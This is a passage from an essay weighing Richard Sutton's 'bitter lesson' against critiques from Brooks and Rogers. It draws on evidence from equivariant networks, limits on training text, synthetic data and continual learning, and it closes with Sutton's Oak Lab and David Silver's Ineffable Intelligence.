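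Brooks's point still partly holds for unusual images. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found that *DINOv3*'s method gave the best starting point for inspecting industrial parts in ordinary colour photographs, but that pre-training on ImageNet's labelled pictures still worked best on X-rays.

Brooks also wrote that most problems needed a person to design a specific network and training regime. This has become much less true. The vision transformer was nearly the same network that language researchers were using, and chemists now train that network on molecules. Somebody had to invent the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that its invention mattered a great deal. Sutton doesn't object to such inventions, provided they scale. Brooks counts any human ingenuity as evidence against Sutton, but Sutton is only warning against ingenuity that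 is specific to one domain, so on this point they are partly arguing about different things.

The complaint about data has held up better. Brooks noted that training sets could hold billions of examples while a person might need only a handful, and image training sets have since grown from ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures to the 4 billion that Smith and colleagues used. One reply is that a network learns new tasks faster after pre-training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model averaged 77.6% on 19 further tasks with 1,000 examples of each, though that is still far more than a handful. Another reply is that people don't start from nothing either. A reader of Brooks's post argued against Sutton that the brain's structure took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Sutton's defenders could accept that and add that evolution is itself an enormous search. In any case, the overtaking claim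 is about which methods perform best in the end, not how much data they need.

Brooks warned that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, and that its power use was starting to leave a significant carbon footprint. He was right that they would be shut out. Anthropic now spends billions of dollars a quarter, while researchers in a university scaling study discussed below stopped enlarging their models once the models filled the memory of a single chip. Brooks also called this approach unsustainable, but so far the spending has continued.

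He predicted that engineers would build chips around particular networks, so that each new problem would need new hardware. The spread of the transformer has largely prevented this, because one kind of chip can serve language, images and molecules. But some lock-in did happen. Today's chips are fastest at multiplying large, dense matrices. Networks with built-in geometry often fit these chips poorly and run slowly, according to the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026). General architectures may therefore owe part of their advantage to hardware that suits them.

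Brooks concluded from seventy years of AI that researchers should count the total cost of a solution, and he added that every solution so far had needed substantial human ingenuity. He called it terribly myopic to count the ingenuity that a method saves and ignore the ingenuity and carbon that it uses elsewhere. This is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't contradict the overtaking claim, which is about performance. It also doesn't settle which approach requires less in total. Work on a general method can be useful in many fields, whereas Deep Blue's patterns for rooks were of no use outside chess.

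### The knowledge in the text

Pre-training an LLM requires no labels, but people wrote the text it learns from. Anna Rogers, a language processing researcher, bases an argument on this in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), a post in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. Rogers separates a hard reading of Sutton, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge lose to methods relying on computation. Rogers thinks few language researchers hold the hard reading, and asks whether LLMs fit even the soft one.

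Sutton writes about researchers who use their own knowledge of a domain, but leaves out the knowledge in the material a system trains on. This omission matters little for chess and Go, his opening examples, because a program can generate its own game positions, choose which ones to learn from, and get equally reliable information from all of them. With text, developers depend on what people have already written, and its quality varies with why they wrote it. Rogers thinks text generated by models has the same problem, since those models learned from people too. On this view, scaling has made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge while giving researchers less control over it.

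Developers also choose training data to suit their tests. They train small models on different mixtures of text, see which mixture scores best on a chosen set of benchmarks, and use it for the large model. Rogers compares this to how engineers used to write hundreds of language patterns by hand as rules. Developers now gather hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. This works for the few patterns that make up most of language, because almost any large sample will include them. But there are many rare patterns, and developers don't know which ones their data has missed.

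Choosing benchmarks is like writing rules by hand in that both involve deciding what a system should be good at. But a hand-written rule covers the cases its author had in mind, while a model trained on well-chosen text also learns patterns that nobody looked for, and learns more of them with more computation.

Rogers's main example of a benchmark is out of date. OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the benchmark's creators had not disclosed this. Rogers took the episode as a sign that even OpenAI thought task-specific human knowledge was the best strategy. Rogers mentions that Google's Gemini 3 had reportedly scored higher without such access, but doesn't trust the results of closed systems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised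 version of FrontierMath's hardest tier and solved the only problem there that no AI had yet solved. Seeing a benchmark in advance can inflate a score on it, but it can't explain the proofs of open problems that followed that autumn, because nobody had the answers to those.

Those proofs point to a larger gap in the argument. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates its own attempts and learns from the ones that succeed, so training data are almost as easy to generate as positions in Go. People still supply the problems and the checker, and the model starts from human text, so the closest parallel is the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it played against itself. Rogers cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that this kind of reinforcement learning currently takes more knowledge engineering than pre-training. Even so, the model can find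 solutions that no person had written down.

The loophole remains where no program can check the results. Rogers gives the example of a customer service chatbot that learns by trial and error on real customers, who would bear the consequences of its mistakes. Rogers thinks AI that models human knowledge, rather than physics or logic, will always depend on new contributions from people, and so will need ways to credit and reward them.

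This argument doesn't refute Sutton's essay, which is about knowledge that researchers design into a system, not text that other people wrote. But it does weaken the claim that LLMs prove him right, because a method that depends on billions of pages of human writing is poor evidence that human knowledge doesn't matter.

### Symmetry in physical data

Physics allows a cleaner test of built-in structure than language or photographs, because some of its symmetries are exact. Suppose a model predicts the energy of a water molecule and the force on each atom. If the molecule turns by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same and the force arrows turn by 90 degrees with it. A network is equivariant if its outputs always follow its inputs in this way:

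*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the molecule, *g* is a rotation and *f* is the network. Engineers can build layers that satisfy the equation for any weights, or they can train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the data (data augmentation) until it approximately satisfies the equation.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches on simulated collisions between solid objects. They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict where the objects would move next, and varied the training computation *C* a thousandfold, from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The best achievable errors followed these curves:

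- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / *C*^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / *C*^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's at every budget. Its lead was larger when data was scarce, but data augmentation removed the extra lead when the ordinary network could train on the same data thousands of times.

This is evidence against obstruction, though not strong evidence. The exponents are too close to tell apart statistically. Taken literally, the curves would meet at around 10^27 operations, a hundred million times more than the largest run used. Brehmer and colleagues also counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. By their formula, ten times more computation would cut the ordinary transformer's error by almost half, so if the equivariant network ran ten times slower, it would lose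 nearly all of its advantage.

A larger effect appeared in models of atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict energies and forces, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The error fell as a power of computation, with a different exponent for different designs. The last column is calculated from these exponents.

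| Network | What it builds in about rotation | Exponent | Error left after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | nothing | 0.142 | 72% |
| MC-EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | more detailed geometric shapes that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

By these figures, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale, the opposite of what the obstruction claim predicts. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. The networks differ in more than symmetry, so the table alone can't show that symmetry is the cause. But giving eSEN more detailed geometric features within the same design also raised its exponent.

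Other researchers disagree about how much such results show. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes an earlier test in which a network called NequIP learned faster from extra data with equivariant features than without them, even when the number of weights was the same. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such gains often disappear when researchers control for the extra weights that equivariance adds.

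Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left ordinary transformers, the obvious general competitor, out of their study because training became unstable as the models grew. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained one successfully in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. It had a billion weights and received only the atoms' types and coordinates, plus overall properties such as charge. With the same data and equal training computation, its accuracy on energies and forces was competitive with an equivariant network's.

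The transformer had also learned some of what chemists usually build in. Designers of atom models typically let each atom interact only with others inside a fixed radius. In the transformer's early layers, the influence of one atom on another faded at 6 to 12 ångströms, about the radius that designers choose by hand. In later layers, the range widened for atoms with few neighbours, which a fixed radius doesn't allow. This supports Sutton's view that learning can find such structure. It doesn't yet support the overtaking claim, because the general network only matched the specialised one.

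Some networks without built-in symmetry still learn it from human choices about training. An engineer who trains on rotated copies already knows that rotation shouldn't matter, and puts that knowledge into the data. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) puts it into the training objective instead, which rewards a transformer for treating rotated molecules consistently. With a million training molecules, this gave an error on forces of 255 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 600 for training on rotated copies. Brooks could fairly call both methods examples of knowledge that moved. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve the exponent, though they tried only one simple version.

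Developers are also divided over whether to build symmetry into their models. Google DeepMind dropped built-in rotational symmetry from AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, because it found the model didn't need it. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues kept it in models trained on extremely large datasets, and report leading speed and excellent accuracy in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026). Speed had been one of the main arguments for leaving symmetry out. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* advises against any general rule, because the value of exact symmetry depends on the problem and the amount of data.

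Almost everyone builds in one symmetry, so that the order in which a program lists identical atoms makes no difference. Twenty atoms can be listed in about 2.4 billion billion orders, far too many to cover by adding shuffled copies to the training data. The ordinary transformer in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment had this symmetry by design, so even their general method had some built-in structure. *Position* even says that atom models without it fail entirely. Kreiman and colleagues saw the symmetry emerge from training alone, but they don't recommend leaving it out, since it is so easy to build in.

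## Sutton's case that language models repeat the mistake

In September 2025 Sutton told Patel that LLMs are clearly a way of using massive computation, but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. Adding more of that knowledge makes them better, which feels good, as it did to the researchers in his historical cases. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to do much better in the end, which would make LLMs another method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

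In August 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. He considered them positive because taking in the internet let them scale enormously with computation, but said they may become negative because that supply of knowledge is limited and could eventually hold them back. He also called them an amazing scientific breakthrough, since symbolic methods had held out in language, but estimated that fluent language is only 20% to 25% of intelligence.

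### How much text is left

Sutton's simplest reason is that the internet is finite. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. At those rates, computation would increase about a thousandfold in five years, while web text would increase by 16%.

Researchers have already postponed their forecast date for running out of text once. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate of the usable stock to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose because carefully filtered web pages had proved better for training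 than collections of books and papers, and because models can train on the same text several times without much loss.

The date also depends on how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. They often use more than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends, because a small model trained on extra text costs less to run than a larger one of similar quality. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used five times the recommended amount, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times.

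The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality public text, and says training sets are already approaching that limit. Epoch AI's researchers had reached the same number in 2022, before their revision, so the gap probably depends largely on what counts as high quality. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives training sets of up to 20 trillion tokens, and estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds more than 100 trillion. Developers may therefore be short of good text while plenty of ordinary text remains. People are also writing a smaller share of new text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable pages had text that AI had written or edited, and that the share was rising by about 8 percentage points a year.

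Kim and colleagues tested what extra computation can do when the text is fixed. They gave models only 200 million tokens and let them train for as long as was useful. With the usual settings, more rereading or a larger model eventually made results worse, because the model fitted the training text too closely. The best loss was 3.75. Two changes helped:

- They penalised large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual. Larger models then kept improving, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.
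- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With ever more and ever larger models, the estimated limit fell to 3.17.

That corresponds to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct next token from about 2.4% to 4.2%. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. This figure is partly extrapolated, but averaging five actual models already gave a 3.75-fold saving in text. In a separate test on mathematical text, eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion.

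So computation can partly replace text, which weakens Sutton's argument, but the supply of text is still a limit. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a leading model uses, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving in text stays roughly constant at larger scales. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the amount of text should double whenever computation quadruples. If computation quadruples every year, the growing need for text cancels a 5.17-fold saving in a little over two years.

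### Imitation and goals

Sutton would object to LLMs even if text were unlimited. He told Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world predicts what will happen. A reinforcement learning program acts and then receives a reward that measures how well it did. In Sutton's view, a program that only imitates has no goal, so there is no standard for judging its replies right or wrong.

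This is why Sutton rejects the common defence that pre-training gives a model a good "prior", meaning a reasonable starting point for later learning. He argues that prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, so the term makes no sense without some truth to test the guess against.

Patel replied that a pre-trained model gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those. Patel also called next-token prediction "very short-horizon RL", because the model predicts a token and is then adjusted using the real one. In an October 2025 essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel likewise treated imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous. The comparison is only partly right, because the text used in pre-training was written by people and the model's predictions don't affect what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the program's own actions shape its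 later experience.

The practical half of Patel's reply is stronger. Sutton himself said that where a reward defines the right action, people can supply prior knowledge and the program can check it. Reinforcement learning after pre-training provides that kind of reward. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like computation or planning, whereas in the physical world a program has to learn what its actions lead to.

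They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn a lot by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that nobody could work them out alone. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small layer on top of the trial-and-error learning and prediction that people share with other animals. Nobody shows an infant which muscles to move. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

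Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, by contrast sees LLMs less as animals that grow through experience than as ghosts distilled from human writing, and thinks improving them is a legitimate path, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article on Sutton and synthetic data. If that is right, the squirrel example is weak evidence about whether LLMs will keep improving. Sutton's forecast is about which systems will perform best, and a machine doesn't have to learn as animals do to outperform others.

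### Creativity and discovery

In June 2026 Sutton put the argument about goals into a more precise form in a talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery". As The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports, he said discovery takes three steps:

1. Variation: produce different possibilities.
2. Evaluation: test which of them are good.
3. Selective retention: keep the good ones and build on them.

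Evolution, the scientific method, search and reinforcement learning all work this way. A purely generative model can produce new ideas, but it can't identify which are valuable, so it loses them. When its output is good, Sutton argued, the quality usually comes from the human examples. A person can evaluate the output, for instance by picking the best of several images, or a program can check for a result such as checkmate, a valid proof or code that runs.

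Sutton listed systems that he thinks are already capable of true discovery, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, AlphaFold and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. AlphaFold is an odd choice because it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined, although it does estimate how reliable its predictions are. Claude Code is the more important concession because it runs on an LLM that was first trained on human text.

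The talk therefore has a much narrower target than the 2025 interview. It criticises models that don't evaluate their output as they run, but leading LLMs can now do so with reinforcement learning, tools and tests. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, released that autumn, were both new and correct. In mathematics and programming, at least, the lack of evaluation is no longer a good objection to LLM-based systems.

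Sutton's argument still applies where nobody has a reliable test. A model can propose a business strategy or a theory of history, but no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. Models also don't retain everything they discover. If Claude Code finds a clever solution, the user keeps the code, but the model's weights don't change.

### Learning in use

Sutton finds it strange to expect expert performance from a system that has stopped learning. An LLM can use what a person tells it only while that information is in its context, the text it can process at one time. He thinks the information should go into the weights, so that the system itself changes. Continuing to update the weights during use is called continual learning, though Sutton dislikes the term because he thinks all learning is continual.

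Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, compared this with people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their body is. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet, as the brain replaces something that had been true for decades.

Replying to this kind of argument in February 2026, Amodei told Patel that continual learning may not be a barrier, because models learn so much within their context. A context of a million tokens holds about 800,000 words, or more than 50 hours of reading. That may well be enough for one project, but it is less clearly enough for years in a job or for a skill that the model's existing weights handle badly.

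Updating the weights after every conversation, the obvious solution, can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training an ordinary network on one new example damages what it learned before. Javed gave two examples of partial continual learning already in use, the Tab autocomplete and the Composer model from the programming company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the model in one large batch, which avoids the worst of the forgetting. Batch updates don't let one person teach a private copy of the model something specific.

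Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. First, the network would learn a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far that weight moves in response to an example. Most step sizes would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge. The second change concerns random weights, which ordinary training introduces only at the start, so their variety gradually declines. The network would instead keep adding units with random weights and retain the useful ones. Sutton and his colleagues have published a method of this second kind, called continual backprop.

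The fix is still a research plan, and he hopes to combine the two changes well within a couple of years. Javed thinks developers couldn't simply add it to an existing LLM and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while acquiring its knowledge.

Forgetting is part of a wider problem that Sutton described to Patel. Standard training makes a network solve the problems in its training data, but nothing in the method favours solutions that also work well on other problems. When a network does generalise well, he said, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. Patel objected that earlier systems could barely do a basic mathematics problem, while LLMs now solve many kinds of olympiad problems. Sutton answered that LLMs have been trained on so much unknown material that it is hard to tell why they succeed. That is a fair warning about the evidence,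 but it also makes his own explanation hard to test. When Patel then said that developers are increasingly satisfied with the designs programming agents produce, Sutton repeated that nothing in the algorithms makes them generalise well.

### The big world and synthetic data

Sutton argues that a system can't be taught everything before its release, citing the big world hypothesis, which Javed set out in a paper. It holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because the world contains many other agents. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients want, and no training set could include all of that in advance.

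Sutton applied the same idea when he called synthetic data, which models or programs generate, "a big mistake". A program that simulates the world is tiny compared with the world, so it will get things wrong. His example was what his interviewers were thinking at that moment, which mattered to him but no simulator could supply.

Javed objected that people have to decide which synthetic data are good. If you want a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, you first need experts who know what data would teach it that. The investor Sonya Huang said that some newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replied that engineers have to keep finding and correcting the simulator's errors. He accepts simulation, but wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

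Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's Phi-4 trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues found that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the last, a problem researchers call model collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that collapse occurs when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when the two accumulate together.

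Kim and colleagues' experiments bear directly on Javed's objection. The researchers had a model generate text without any prompt, mixed it with the original human text, and trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model clearly outperformed the one that generated the text, and nobody had to choose topics, write prompts or design a reward. However, this method only extracts more from the same 200 million tokens, so a model can't learn anything from it about a drone's motors or a client's wishes that the original text left out.

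"A big mistake" is therefore too sweeping. Synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risk of model collapse is greater where answers are hard to verify, as in strategic planning or creative writing. Answers about Sutton's examples, other people's minds and the physical world, are also hard to check.

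One worry is that this will slow AI down, because AI would need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and other data shortages, and concludes that they would slow very rapid AI progress without preventing it. Patel has also come to expect faster progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November Patel forecast that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, the kind of field where Sutton's criticisms are weakest.

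### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

None of this shows that human text is a bad place to start. Sutton's argument that it is still rests on the history of the field, where he thinks people who started from human knowledge got locked into it. He told Patel that this explanation was speculation.

The big world hypothesis could support the opposite conclusion. If the world is too large for any agent to learn, it seems wasteful to spend computation rediscovering what people already know. Sutton answers that digital agents can be copied, so only one has to learn something and the rest can start from there. Many agents would then benefit from the same computation, but the first would still have to learn without relying on human knowledge.

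Two new companies are trying to build systems that learn from experience. On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced that he and Javed had left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found one of them, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. His plan builds on his design from *The Oak Architecture*, in which every part of the agent keeps learning and the agent continually forms new abstractions to plan with.

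The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the company's long-term goal is a system with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed thinks this is impossible with current technology but could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton assumes that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years. To reach 20 watts by then, the system would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Five years would bring only a tenfold gain, so to reach the goal that soon it would have to run on 200 watts today.

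David Silver, another former student of Sutton's and a leader of the AlphaGo work, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), published on April 27 by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, reports a valuation of $5.1 billion and says the company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." AlphaGo Zero used the same approach, but Ineffable does not have the fixed rules that made Go so easy to simulate.

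Ineffable's project is a stricter test of Sutton's forecast than Oak Lab's. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, and that the real disagreement is about letting models learn afterwards. Oak Lab's algorithms could therefore succeed inside a new LLM, which would support Sutton's view of continual learning but not his claim that LLMs are the wrong place to start. If Ineffable's system outperformed the best LLMs without using any human text, it would support both claims. Javed also expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, so poor early results from Oak Lab would be only weak evidence against them.
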